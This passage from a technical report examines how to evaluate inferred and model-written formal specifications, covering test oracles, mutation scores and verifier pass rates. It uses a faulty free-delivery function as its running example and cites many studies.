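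Oca's best example is a method in the Spring framework that converts a collection into another type. If the collection already has a suitable type, the method returns it unchanged. Oca reported exactly that, while Daikon reported only that the method leaves one field unchanged. Oca's condition is much more informative, but it closely restates an `if` statement in the method. If the programmer had got that statement wrong, a model that restated it would have produced a condition that was true on every run but still wrong. By restating the code, a tool can avoid reporting conditions that hold only in the tests, and so have a low false-positive rate, whether or not the code is right.

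### What better tests change

Chircop, Colombo and Micallef (2017), in *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference*, came closer to using an independent statement of intent. They built a small banking system of 1,549 lines and wrote a 917-condition specification of how it should behave. They ran Daikon with nine combinations of tests and compared its output with the specification. Four of the nine combinations show the pattern. Branch coverage is the share of the program's decision outcomes that the tests exercise.

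| Tests | Branch coverage | Recall | Precision | Incorrect conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.2% | 20.5% | 26.7% | 517 |
| 46 | 16.9% | 52.5% | 31.8% | 1,032 |
| 94 | 86.7% | 95.7% | 27.7% | 2,294 |
| 140 | 90.4% | 97.9% | 27.7% | 2,340 |

More tests helped Daikon find nearly all the conditions in the specification, but the number of incorrect conditions grew almost as fast as the number of correct ones. The tests reached more of the program but used few different values in each part. For example, Daikon could conclude that a deposit must be at least 35, when the system should accept any amount from zero. In another case, it reported that an amount was always 50, 100 or 200.

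The high recall is also less reassuring than it looks, because recall gives every condition equal weight. Daikon did not report in any of the nine runs that a deposit raises the balance by the amount deposited. This is the whole purpose of a deposit, yet a specification can omit it and still score 97.9%.

Chircop and colleagues then made their reference specification less independent of Daikon by adding conditions that Daikon reported and that they had not written down but thought correct. The 311 additions brought the total to 1,228 conditions, and recall with all the tests fell to 77.7%. Oddly, the run with all the tests found only 56 of the additions. Either the extra tests contradicted some of the other 255, or Daikon expressed them differently.

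Adding overlooked requirements is reasonable, and people often recognise a requirement only when they see it. But a reviewer who already believes that the program works can easily mistake its behaviour for a requirement. Chircop and colleagues believed that their system worked, and considered it essential that it had no faults, because they wanted to infer a correct specification. Their experiment measures how much of a correct program Daikon can describe, so we can't tell from it what Daikon would have done with an incorrect one.

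### Breaking a rule to see whether it matters

In *Testing Mined Specifications*, Gabel and Su scored specifications without a complete reference. They reasoned that a true specification is one a program must follow to work correctly. If a miner reports that `a` must come before `b`, their tool changes the program so that `a` happens after `b`, and runs the tests. The rule is unnecessary if the tests still pass and probably true if they fail.

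They applied this to 7,848 mined rules from ten large Java programs:

| Result | Rules |
|---|---|
| The program broke the rule and still passed its tests | 4,303 |
| The program crashed before it could break the rule | 1,845 |
| The tool found no way to break the rule | 963 |
| Breaking the rule made the program fail | 737 |

The tool showed that 55% of the rules were unnecessary and judged 9% likely to be true. Gabel and Su examined 25 of the rejected rules by hand and agreed with every rejection. For 476 of the 737 likely rules, the altered program completed the reordered calls and failed only later. In the search library Lucene, for example, saving changes to an index after closing it corrupts the index without any immediate error. A person reading the code could easily miss such a rule.

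The method depends on what counts as a test failure. Gabel and Su allow using the developers' own tests, which may contain evidence of intent. They also allow running the original program, which they call "assumed-correct", on random inputs, recording its outputs and treating any later difference as a failure.

Their tool handles only the order of calls, but applying the same idea to the delivery rule shows how much the choice between developers' tests and recorded outputs matters. Under the mined rule, an order of 50 does not qualify for free delivery. Changing `>` to `>=` breaks this rule and happens to repair the function. If the developers never wrote a test for an order of 50, all their tests still pass and the method correctly rejects the rule. If the recorded outputs include an order of 50, the repaired program's output differs from the record and the method confirms the fault as a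 requirement. The missing test is not a dependable safeguard, because if the shop wanted free delivery only above 50, the same tests would still pass and the method would reject a correct rule.

The tool never accepts an intended rule that the program already breaks. Before each experiment, it checks that the original program obeys the rule. If the program doesn't and the tests pass, the tool treats the rule as false. Gabel and Su acknowledge that "truly sound reasoning about specifications requires specifications".

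### Using the output for practical work

A mined specification can also be evaluated by how much it helps with another task. Kang and Lo gave DICE's models to a fuzzer, a program that sends varied messages to a server to find bugs. On a file-transfer server, the share of code lines that the fuzzer reached rose from 57% to 69%, but on a video-streaming server it hardly changed. The fuzzer needs a model that shows which messages lead deeper into the server as it currently behaves, so a model that copied the server's faults could be just as useful.

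Mashhadi and Hemmati (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Practicality of Specification Mining Algorithms*, tried to use mined models on two real bugs in a commercial drone autopilot with more than 500,000 lines of code. They recorded the faulty behaviour, hoping that a state machine would help developers find its cause. The recordings reached hundreds of gigabytes within minutes, so the researchers asked the developers which functions and variables mattered and removed repeated events. Even then, 75% of the runs, across 60 configurations of the mining tool, crashed or ran out of time. The rest produced models without the variable values needed for debugging. A high score on small library classes is evidently weak evidence that a miner can cope with a large industrial program. The study doesn't test whether mined models capture intent, because a model that accurately reproduced the fault would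 have counted as a success.

Arvan and colleagues ran the most relevant practical test, using 25 real bugs with both the faulty program and the developers' fix. They ran each tool on the faulty version, leaving out the tests that reveal the bug. They then ran those tests to find which inferred conditions failed. A bug counted as exposed if at least one of these conditions never failed in the fixed version's tests. Oca exposed nine bugs and Daikon four, although Oca's lead came mostly from one project, where it exposed five bugs and Daikon exposed one.

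In one case, rounding could make a statistics method return a tiny negative number when it was documented to return zero. Both tools had inferred that the result is never negative, which was what the programmer intended but was not true of the code. The tools could report this property only because the researchers had withheld the test that contradicted it.

The fixed version gives evidence of what the developers wanted when it differed from what the code did, which the other evaluations mostly lack. But Arvan and colleagues used it only to confirm the successes. They did not count the conditions that held on the faulty version and failed on the fixed one, which would include the specifications that merely copied the code.

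The methods differ in which of three errors they can reveal. A mined specification can include a rule that holds only because of the tests used, such as "every total is a multiple of 20", include a rule that copies a fault, such as "an order of 50 does not qualify", or omit a rule that the developers intended.

| Method | Accident of the tests | Copied fault | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference drawn from the library | yes | no, copying raises the score | only if the library obeys the rule |
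| Reference written from requirements | yes | yes | yes |
| Labels from further test runs | often | no | no |
| Labels from people | usually | only with evidence of intent that contradicts the code | no, raters see only what the tool reports |
| Breaking the rule, developers' tests | often | sometimes | no |
| Breaking the rule, recorded outputs | often | no, the fault passes as a requirement | no |
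| Real bug with its fix | yes, if the fixed version's tests are varied enough | yes, if the evaluator counts rules that fail after the fix | yes, if the rule would have exposed the bug |

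## Choosing a reference for what the code should do

An evaluator has to decide what evidence will stand for intent before scoring anything. As we saw with the reference state machines, this choice can reverse a ranking. Software testers face the same difficulty, known as the oracle problem, because for most programs nobody has worked out the right answers in advance. Barr and colleagues surveyed the problem before language models were in wide use, organising the known ways of obtaining an oracle and showing that testers often lack a strong one.

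### Where an oracle gets its authority

Two identical assertions can deserve different amounts of trust if one comes from a requirements document and the other from a model's guess. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, therefore sort oracles by their source of authority, which is what a person would cite to defend the verdict, and keep this separate from the mechanism that decides between pass and fail. The label "LLM as a judge", for example, describes only a mechanism, because the model may be applying a written requirement, a person's criteria or its own general knowledge.

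They distinguish seven sources. For the shop's delivery function, which wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50, the sources would work like this:

| Source of authority | Evidence in this case | Verdict on an order of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | a requirements document that reads "free from 50" | free |
| Current implementation | the function, or tests that record what it does | not free |
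| Separate implementation | the same rule in the shop's phone app | whatever the app does |
| Earlier version | last year's copy of the function | whatever the old copy did |
| Model's own knowledge | how shops usually word such offers | the model's best guess |
| A person's criteria | the shop manager's answer to the question | whatever the manager decides |
| Signs of failure in any program | a crash or malformed output | none, as the function runs normally |

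Mughal and Bilal's example is a function that recognises leap years. A model's own knowledge is an excellent source for that function because, unlike delivery rules, the leap-year rule is the same everywhere.

For their review, Mughal and Bilal searched three databases for peer-reviewed work published since 2021 in which a language model supplies or helps determine an oracle. They selected 54 studies from 2,436 records and found another 29 by following citations, making 83 in total. A language model screened the records first. The two researchers then independently checked every record it kept and a sample of 207 it rejected, and found one mistaken rejection.

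In 35 of the 83 studies, the oracle is based mainly on a specification, most often prose such as code comments or requirements. In 17, about a fifth, it is based mainly on the current implementation, which cannot reveal a fault already in the code. Another 17 rely mainly on the model's own knowledge. The rest rely mainly on a person's criteria (7), a separate implementation (5) or an earlier version (2).

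Mughal and Bilal count existing tests as part of the current implementation, because the tools they reviewed treat tests as a record of what the code does. An evaluator can be more selective, since a developer's handwritten test for an order of exactly 50 is good evidence of intent, while a generated test may only repeat the program's output.

In the review, 52 studies checked the model's oracle by comparing it with a known one, and only 13 used mutants to test whether it catches planted faults. As with the miners, such a comparison is only as reliable as its reference, and 20 of the studies took their ground truth from existing tests.

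Mughal and Bilal argue that an oracle can be no more trustworthy than its source. This is a conceptual claim, and they did not measure how often each source is wrong. They also point out that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested implementation. They excluded specifications used only in proofs, so their figures apply better to test oracles than to contracts written for a verifier.

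### Requirements that hold for any program

Some requirements need no reference for intent. If a C program writes past the end of an array, the language doesn't define what happens. The result depends on what lies next in memory, and an attacker may be able to exploit it. An evaluator can therefore require a program to be free of memory errors without knowing what the program is for. For example, a shop's software should have no memory errors whether the shop means to offer free delivery on orders of 50 or more or only on orders above 50.

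Such requirements suit large-scale checking because nobody has to work out each program's purpose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem. Existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs and check for failures, were the starting point. The researchers automatically converted them into formal specifications, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB makes the programs fail. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

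People still decided some of what counts as correct. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs apply to 239 particular entry points and to a model of the processor and operating system. Whoever wrote a fuzz test chose which functions it calls and how. The proofs also rule out failed assertions, and a developer's assertion can be wrong, like any other specification.

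A program can meet all these requirements and still be useless. For instance, a decompressor that turned every file into zeros might never access the wrong memory. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. That proof needed the standard as a reference from outside the code.

The shop's mistake is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as a conflict between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules for how it should work. The paper notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For instance, `total > 50` runs without error on every order.

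### Five practical references

**Written requirements** are usually the best place to start, because they can record what somebody wanted before any code existed. They are easy to read, but turning them into something a machine can check takes a lot of work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes an attempt to formalise a research paper, in which people had to compare every definition and theorem statement with the paper by hand. Preparing those statements was the main human bottleneck and was harder than writing the proofs, partly because Claude's definitions worked but were difficult to read.

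Requirements can be out of date, and they can misstate what the client wanted in the first place. If a person or a model wrote them by reading the code, their agreement with the code is not evidence that the code is right. The version history may help, because a document older than the function is unlikely to have been based on it.

A document derived from code can look much like an independent one. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 165 open-source applications. A coding agent first wrote tests based on each project's own tests and the program's observed behaviour, and an agent then derived a detailed specification from those tests. In 20 cases, the specification included the exact location of an error in the source code, such as line 24 of `main.rs`. The researchers removed these obviously accidental details, but an evaluator would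 find it harder to recognise "free above 50" as an accident. The researchers acknowledge that their specifications, tests and mutants all inherit the reference program's bugs. They accept this because building on existing programs lets them produce the benchmark at scale.

**A bug fix and its discussion** record a decision that the old behaviour was wrong. Projects keep thousands of them, so they are easy to collect, but the discussions take time to read. The discussion matters because the code change alone may not show whether the old code was wrong. If a programmer changes `>` to `>=`, the shop may have corrected a mistake, or it may have adopted a more generous offer, in which case the old code was originally right. A fix can also be incomplete or introduce a new fault.

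The corrected program shares nearly all its code with the faulty one, so it is good evidence about the behaviour that the programmer changed but weak evidence about the rest. Programmers also fix only the faults that somebody noticed and cared about, so an evaluation based on pairs of faulty and corrected code will underrepresent faults that are easy to miss or ignore.

**An earlier version** takes little effort to use, since the evaluator can run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences. But the evaluator can't tell from the comparison alone whether a difference is a new fault, a repaired fault or a deliberate change, and a fault that was there from the beginning produces no difference. This reference depends more heavily on the code under test than the others do. It is most useful when the history contains an unexplained change. If the function used `>=` for three years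 and then acquired a `>` in a commit described as "tidy up", the older version is probably closer to what the shop wants.

**An independent implementation** takes little work if one already exists, as is often the case for published file formats, but a lot if somebody has to write it. It can have its own bugs or correctly implement a different requirement. For example, the code of a shop that wants free delivery only for orders above 50 would be a poor reference for a shop that wants it for orders of 50 or more.

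A reference's value depends on how independent it is. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference above a comparison among existing implementations, and put agreement among several programs written by one model last. To see why, suppose each of three programs has a 10% chance of being wrong about an order of 50. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the mistakes all come from one misreading of the same sentence, the chance is still 10%. Separate teams can share a misreading too, so an evaluator should find out who the programmers were and what they worked from.

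**A domain expert** can answer questions that no document covers, but expert time is scarce. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Anthropic attributed the backlog to a shortage of people to check the work. In a separate project, Anthropic used an agent to write tests for properties that popular Python libraries should have. The tests pointed to hundreds of potential bugs, and the researchers reviewed each one to avoid burdening the libraries' maintainers with false reports.

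Experts can misremember a decision, or may never have known about it. The code can also influence them, as it may have influenced Chircop and colleagues when they added Daikon's output to their own reference. A simple precaution is to ask for the expected result before showing the expert any code or inferred specification. For example, "An order comes to exactly 50. Does the customer pay for delivery?" is a better question than "Is this postcondition right?"

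### Missing and ambiguous requirements

Even a genuine requirements document will leave some questions open. Egashira and colleagues developed a useful way of sorting these cases while refining the specifications for their benchmark. They had agents write programs and tests from each draft specification. When a generated program or test disagreed with the reference, a model classified the cause:

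- The specification was clear and the generated program or test was wrong.
- The specification was missing something or was ambiguous (underspecification).
- The specification stated something different from what the reference program did (contradiction).
- The test environment caused the failure.
- There was not enough information to decide (unknown).

To report a contradiction, the classifier had to quote the conflicting sentence exactly, and the researchers' system rejected the verdict if the quotation did not appear in the document. If the document did not mention the behaviour, the classifier had to choose underspecification. An evaluator of inferred specifications could adopt these rules unchanged to prevent reviewers from treating a missing requirement as support for either side.

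The scheme has no category for a faulty reference program, because Egashira and colleagues define the reference's behaviour as correct. Suppose a document reads "free from 50" and the program charges for delivery at 50. The classifier would report a contradiction, and an agent would then rewrite the document to match the program. This keeps the benchmark's materials consistent. But an evaluator who wants to measure intent needs another category, "the code is wrong", and must not use the program's behaviour to fill gaps in the requirements.

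Ordinary documentation often has such gaps, so an evaluator who uses it should expect many behaviours to be unspecified. Egashira and colleagues gave a coding agent the official documentation of 30 extensively documented applications instead of the benchmark's specifications. Underspecification failures per test tripled, and the share of the agent's tests that the reference program passed fell from 86.7% to 75.4%.

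Ambiguity is harder to notice than a gap, because a reader may settle on one meaning without realising there is another. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, exposed some of these cases by having a model translate each requirement into formal logic five times. They then used a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to search for a situation that one translation allowed and another forbade.

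Their example is a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C for the fluid in a dialysis machine. One translation excluded both limits, another included both, and a third excluded 33 but included 40. The solver returned 33 and 40 as the points of disagreement. This is the same problem as in the delivery example. Of 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines, 12 produced more than one meaning. The model rewrote those 12 using the solver's examples, and each then produced a single meaning.

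The rewritten requirement may have a single meaning but not the intended one, because the model may have removed the ambiguity by choosing the wrong limit. Hall and Eiers therefore pass it to a person for review. Agreement among the five translations also doesn't show that the original requirement is clear. Hall and Eiers note that models tend to resolve ambiguity by defaulting to the most common reading, so a model with a strong tendency towards one reading could produce it all five times. The method is better at finding questions for the requirement's owner than at showing that none remain.

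### Benchmarks the model may have seen

A good reference can still give a misleading result if the model has already seen the answer. In Mughal and Bilal's review, 20 of the 83 studies report contamination, meaning that the test material may have been in the model's training data. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* also lists data leakage among the field's critical challenges. The reviewed studies' most common benchmarks are Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with their fixes (16 studies), and HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with solutions (7 studies), both of which have been public for years.

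Given the faulty version of a well-known Java method, a model may write a specification that captures the intended behaviour because it inferred the intent from the method's name and callers, or because its training data included the fix. If it relied on the fix, the result would overstate how well the model works on a company's private code, which would not be in the training data. Training on public code can also lower a score, because if the faulty version was public for ten years before anyone fixed it, the training data may contain many more copies of the fault than of the correction.

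An evaluator has no reason to exclude general knowledge, such as the leap-year rule, because a model can use it on new code. The problem is memory of the particular test item. Egashira and colleagues disabled internet access so that agents could not look up the original projects, but this doesn't affect what a model learned in training, and their applications include SQLite and Lua, which have been public for decades.

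Private code is the safest material, followed by code that people wrote after the model's training data ended. An evaluator who has to use public code can vary the requirement across cases so that a remembered answer cannot be right in all of them. For example, half the cases could contain a document reading "free from 50" and the other half one reading "free only above 50", with the same function in both.

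### When the evidence does not settle the question

The evaluator may check the documents, the history and the callers and still not know what the shop wanted. Two references may also conflict, for instance if the requirements read "from 50" and the manager remembers "above 50". In either case the verdict should be "intent undetermined", because forcing a choice between faithful and code-copying would turn the evaluator's guess into the ground truth.

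Intent is undetermined only when the answer matters and the evidence doesn't supply it. This verdict does not cover cases where the people responsible have deliberately left something open. If the shop doesn't care in which order its website lists two items with the same price, either order is correct. A specification that requires one of them is too strict, and the evaluator can mark it as such.

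Undetermined cases can change a score considerably. Suppose an evaluator examines 100 statements from inferred specifications, and the references support 70, contradict 10 and leave 20 undetermined. The share of faithful statements is 87.5% if the evaluator drops the undetermined ones, and 90% if they count as valid, as they would have under Hellendoorn and colleagues' labelling rule. The true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how the people responsible for the 20 cases would decide them. The evaluator should report that range and the number of undetermined cases, and send the most important ones to someone with the authority to decide.

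## What verification and mutation scores show

Researchers who evaluate model-written formal specifications usually take the program as the reference. They run a verifier to check whether the program meets the specification. They then make mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, and count how many the specification rejects. Both scores can be computed automatically without establishing what the program was meant to do, so a specification that requires faulty behaviour can still get a perfect score on both.

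### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if every correct program satisfies it, and complete if every incorrect program violates it. Write P ⊨ S for "program P satisfies specification S", and let C be the set of programs that do what is wanted:

- S is sound if P ⊨ S for every P in C.
- S is complete if P ⊭ S for every P outside C.

A faithful specification is both, a weak one is sound but incomplete, and a code-copying one is neither.

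*Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) splits the soundness of a contract into two parts. The precondition must admit only inputs that the function is meant to handle, and on each of those inputs the correct output must satisfy the postcondition. A contract whose precondition admits no input is therefore sound. Such a contract is also useless because it can never catch a faulty program, which only the completeness test reveals.

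Nobody can try a specification on every possible program, and sorting programs into correct and incorrect ones requires knowing the intent. Lahiri notes that the only oracle for a specification is the user. Researchers therefore substitute one given program, P₀, and a set M of its mutants:

- The verifier pass rate is the share of specifications for which a verifier proves P₀ ⊨ S.
- The mutation score of S is the number of mutants in M that violate S, divided by the number in M.

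The pass rate is a proxy for soundness and the mutation score for completeness, but both are measured relative to P₀. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025), which presents FormalBench, a widely reused benchmark of Java programs, calls a specification consistent if its properties are "true with respect to that program", and complete if it states every property that holds of the program. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls a postcondition correct if it admits everything the implementation does. The ideal postcondition admits nothing else, so for the shop's faulty function the ideal is the code-copying specification.

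### Scoring against the faulty delivery function

A mutation tool might produce the four mutants below from the shop's faulty function. Each of the three delivery specifications accepts or rejects each mutant.

| Delivery is free … | Code-copying | Faithful | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 50 (the given code) | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| at 50 or more (mutant) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
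| below 50 (mutant) | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| above 60 (mutant) | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| always (mutant) | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| **Mutants rejected** | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The first mutant repairs the function, but the mutation score counts any change in behaviour as a fault. The code-copying specification therefore gets a point for rejecting the only correct program in the table, and the faithful specification loses a point for accepting it.

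The faithful specification also fails on the given code, because the code's result for an order of 50 differs from what the specification requires. FormalBench's mutation score is defined only for specifications that pass the verifier, so the faithful specification would get no score for this code. A tool that kept only verified specifications and ranked them by mutation score would put the code-copying one first and the weak one second, and would discard the faithful one.

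### Starting from a correct program

The same scores become informative if the evaluator knows from other evidence that P₀ is correct. Suppose the code gives free delivery when `total >= 50`, and four mutants give it for totals above 50, totals below 50, totals above 60, and all totals.

| Specification | Passes on faulty code | Mutants of it rejected | Passes on correct code | Mutants of it rejected |
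|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-copying | yes | 4 of 4 | no | 3 of 4 |
| faithful | no | 3 of 4 | yes | 4 of 4 |
| weak | yes | 1 of 4 | yes | 1 of 4 |

The faithful and code-copying specifications swap places, as the mined state machines did when the reference changed. The weak specification gets the same score in both cases, so a low mutation score is evidence of weakness even when nobody knows whether the program is correct.

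Le-Cong and colleagues made their scores meaningful by checking the programs first. They started with 966 model-written Java programs and kept the 824 that passed the existing tests. They then compared each program with its English description, tried more difficult inputs, and kept 700. DeepSeek-V3, the best model they tested, wrote verifiable specifications for only 16.6% of the programs. Newer systems do far better. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's coding agent Codex call the verifier as it worked, and Codex verified 74% of a 120-program sample from the same benchmark.

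On these programs, a specification that agrees closely with the code also agrees with the intent. But removing the faulty programs also removes any fault that a model could copy, so a model that always transcribes the code would score as well as one that works out what the code is for. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, found that adding the written requirement did not raise the pass rate when the code was correct, which is expected if the code alone is enough for a proof. Misu and colleagues renamed every method `solve()`, so the models had to reason from the code. This is a reasonable way to test code comprehension, but it removes the original method names, which are among the best clues to intent.

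Passing on one correct program doesn't prove that a specification is sound either, because a sound specification must accept every correct program. If the program happens to list items with the same price alphabetically, a specification that requires this order passes, although the shop doesn't care about the order. Its mutation score even rises when it rejects harmless mutants that reverse the order.

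Some researchers compare the generated specification with a reference specification instead. On 50 C programs from real projects, *SpecAgent* reports 96.82% precision and 88.95% recall, counted over individual conditions. Every reference specification verifies against its program, so none can forbid anything the program does, including its faults. Reference specifications can also be too weak. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) checked the existing CLEVER benchmark with property-based testing, which generates many inputs in search of a violation, and found 16 postconditions that omitted part of the required behaviour.

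### What a passing specification can leave out

A verifier can accept a specification that requires nothing. Misu and colleagues tested 11 prompts with six models, along with two older tools, on two Java benchmarks. The verifier OpenJML accepted 14,936 of the resulting specifications. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they placed no requirement on the result. In 1,888 cases the output was the original method with no specification attached. One combination of prompt and model appeared to verify 38.5% of FormalBench, but all 255 of its successes were methods returned without a specification.

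Houdini, a tool that predates language models, had the highest pass rates in the study, 94.2% and 66.9% on the two benchmarks. It fills in templates to produce many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier assumes preconditions are true and so never disproves them, which lets contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input. For the delivery function, such a precondition might require the total to be both above and below 50. No order meets it, so the verifier can prove any postcondition.

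SpecAgent checks for weak postconditions without using mutants. It calls the function twice with the same input, and the verifier must prove from the contract alone that the results are equal. The weak delivery specification fails because it allows an order of 20 to get free delivery on one call but not on the other. The faithful and code-copying specifications both pass because each allows only one result for every order.

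### What a rejected mutant shows

A specification with obvious gaps can still have a mutation score of 77%. Le-Cong and colleagues had people label 20 specifications. The eight that the labellers judged complete had an average mutation score of 91%, and the 12 they judged incomplete averaged 77%. The score tends to rank specifications in the right order, but most mutants are crude, so a specification can reject the majority of them and still miss the one that matters. In the delivery example, the correct and faulty code behave differently only for an order of exactly 50.

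A benchmark-wide average can be even less informative. In the FormalBench study, the model CodeLlama-34B had a mutation score of 100% but a pass rate of 0.1%, which amounts to one specification across 700 programs.

Misu and colleagues examined how FormalBench scores specifications of a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A model-written specification covered only lowercase letters and accepted any capital letter as the result. It rejected 36% of 33 mutants. An exact specification rejected 94%, and could not reach 100% because two mutants behaved just like the original. An empty specification scored 9%, because OpenJML could not prove a range check in the mutated code and any failed verification counts as a detection.

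In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27% of mutant detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant, while 32% were timeouts and 40% were other verification failures. The FormalBench score still agreed better with human ratings of completeness than Misu and colleagues' measure did on the same sample. It may therefore be a fair way to compare specifications, but it is a poor measure of how much of a program's behaviour any one of them covers.

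Completeness scores also depend on the choice of mutants. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) counts a postcondition as complete only if it rejects every mutant, and uses some mutants generated by fixed rules and others written by language models. For Claude 4.5, the share of complete postconditions was 20.7% with all the mutants and 29.4% without the model-written ones. For LLaMA-4, the share rose from 9.4% to 12.8% without the rule-based ones. Each family evidently contains faults that the other lacks. Mutants from real mistakes are a useful addition, and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) includes wrong answers that people submitted to programming problems. The paper acknowledges that, because its evaluation tests mutants on selected inputs, rejecting a mutant shows only that the specification rejects at least one of the wrong outputs observed.

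### Testing specifications on known outputs

Spec-Harness avoids proofs about whole programs. It takes an input and the correct output, replaces the method's body with a stub that returns that output, and asks the verifier whether the specification permits it. It then alters the output, for example by adding 1, and asks again. The result is four scores:

- Post-correctness is the share of correct outputs that the postcondition accepts.
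- Post-completeness is the share of altered outputs that it rejects.
- Pre-correctness is the share of valid inputs that the precondition admits.
- Pre-completeness is the share of invalid inputs that it excludes.

The separate scores show which part of the contract is wrong and whether it is too strict or too loose. Spec-Harness counts a verdict only if the verifier proves it, so a timeout no longer counts as a detection. Of the verified specifications, 65.2% accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs, 40.1% rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones, and 35.6% did both.

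The correct outputs come from running a reference implementation, so these scores depend on the code, as the others do. If the reference were the shop's faulty function, "50, not free" would count as a correct case and "50, free" as an altered one. The specification that copies the code would then get full marks for its postcondition.

The precondition scores have a separate problem, even when the code is correct. Spec-Harness treats an input as valid if the method returns normally and invalid if it fails. The delivery function returns false for a total of −3 instead of failing, so a precondition that excludes negative totals would lose points even though the shop might want it.

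Misu and colleagues also gave these scores to coding agents as feedback. On one benchmark, the share of tasks where Claude Code's specification met both postcondition thresholds rose from 52% to 62%, while the share that verified fell from 86% to 74%. Anyone looking only at the verification rate would have concluded that the specifications were getting worse.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, also tested specifications on concrete cases. They gave six models the description and a correct implementation of each of 164 short Python problems and asked for specifications in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A model then had to prove that each specification accepted the correct output in every test case, an average of about 756 per problem. A specification failed if the model could prove that it accepted any of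 10 wrong outputs per problem, which were taken from mutants. The success rate ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

These percentages are low, but so was the score for the human-written specifications. Experts wrote and cross-reviewed a specification for every problem, yet the best prover, Gemini, could complete the proofs for the correct outputs on only 30.49% of them. Most of the other human specifications are probably fine. A failed proof may mean that the specification is wrong or that the prover was too weak, and Yang and colleagues stress that the failure alone does not show which. Gemini's 28.05% is therefore close to the highest score that good specifications could have received under this method.

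The wrong outputs did not change any model's score, because every specification that passed on the correct outputs was also judged to reject the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications that pass so many cases are usually precise, which is plausible for short problems. But the researchers did not require a proof when the model judged that a specification rejected a wrong output, so a weak specification could have passed because the model misjudged it.

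### Hiding the code from the model

A model that never sees the implementation cannot copy its faults. Richter and Wehrheim gave three models only the name, signature and description of each of 164 Python functions and asked for contracts. They scored the contracts against a correct implementation and a human-written precondition, so their precondition test, unlike Spec-Harness's, doesn't depend on which inputs make the code fail.

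When Richter and Wehrheim asked for preconditions as well as postconditions, between 66.7% and 81.1% of the specifications were sound, depending on the model. With an earlier prompt that asked only for postconditions, 11.5% to 13.4% were sound. "Sound" here means that the checking tool, CrossHair, found no violation within 60 seconds, which is weaker than a proof. Leaving out preconditions can cause false alarms. For example, one function finds the largest prime factor of a number that is greater than 1 and not prime. The earlier method produced a postcondition that described the output reasonably but failed when the input was 1, which the function was never meant to accept.

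The completeness test used faulty programs that ChatGPT had written from the same descriptions, with a median of 55 per problem. Between 12.9% and 29.9% of the sound contracts allowed CrossHair to catch every faulty program. Together, though, the sound contracts for each problem caught 69% to 74% of the faulty programs. A reader who saw only the second set of figures would get a much more favourable impression.

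Of the designs described so far, this one best measures whether a model can express intent, because the evidence the model receives differs from the evidence used to score it. It does not measure what happens when the model also has the code, which many developers will supply when they ask for a specification.

### Real faults and missing scope

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects, each with a known fix. The fixed code must pass verification against its specification, and the original code must fail. A specification that copied the original fault would fail both tests. Most mutants of the fixed code must also fail. Because one correct program is not enough to establish soundness, language-model auditors also write other correct implementations, which should pass, and faulty ones, which should fail.

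In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of some histograms because it calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to enclose every original point and touch the outermost ones. The old code violates this requirement, which states what the user wanted without specifying how to calculate it.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications from the issue and the repository, without access to the fix. An average of 56% passed the audit across three verifiers. Only 3.9% failed because a faulty implementation could satisfy them, while 42.5% failed because they covered only some of the functions involved. The paper calls this incomplete coverage a failure of faithfulness, using the word more narrowly than this report does.

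A fix to the delivery rule could have the same problem. Suppose a banner on the website also tells customers with exactly 50 in their basket to spend 1 more for free delivery. The postcondition "free exactly when the total is 50 or more" is sound and complete for `free_delivery`, but it places no requirement on the banner. Mutating `free_delivery` will never reveal the missing requirement, because it concerns a different function.

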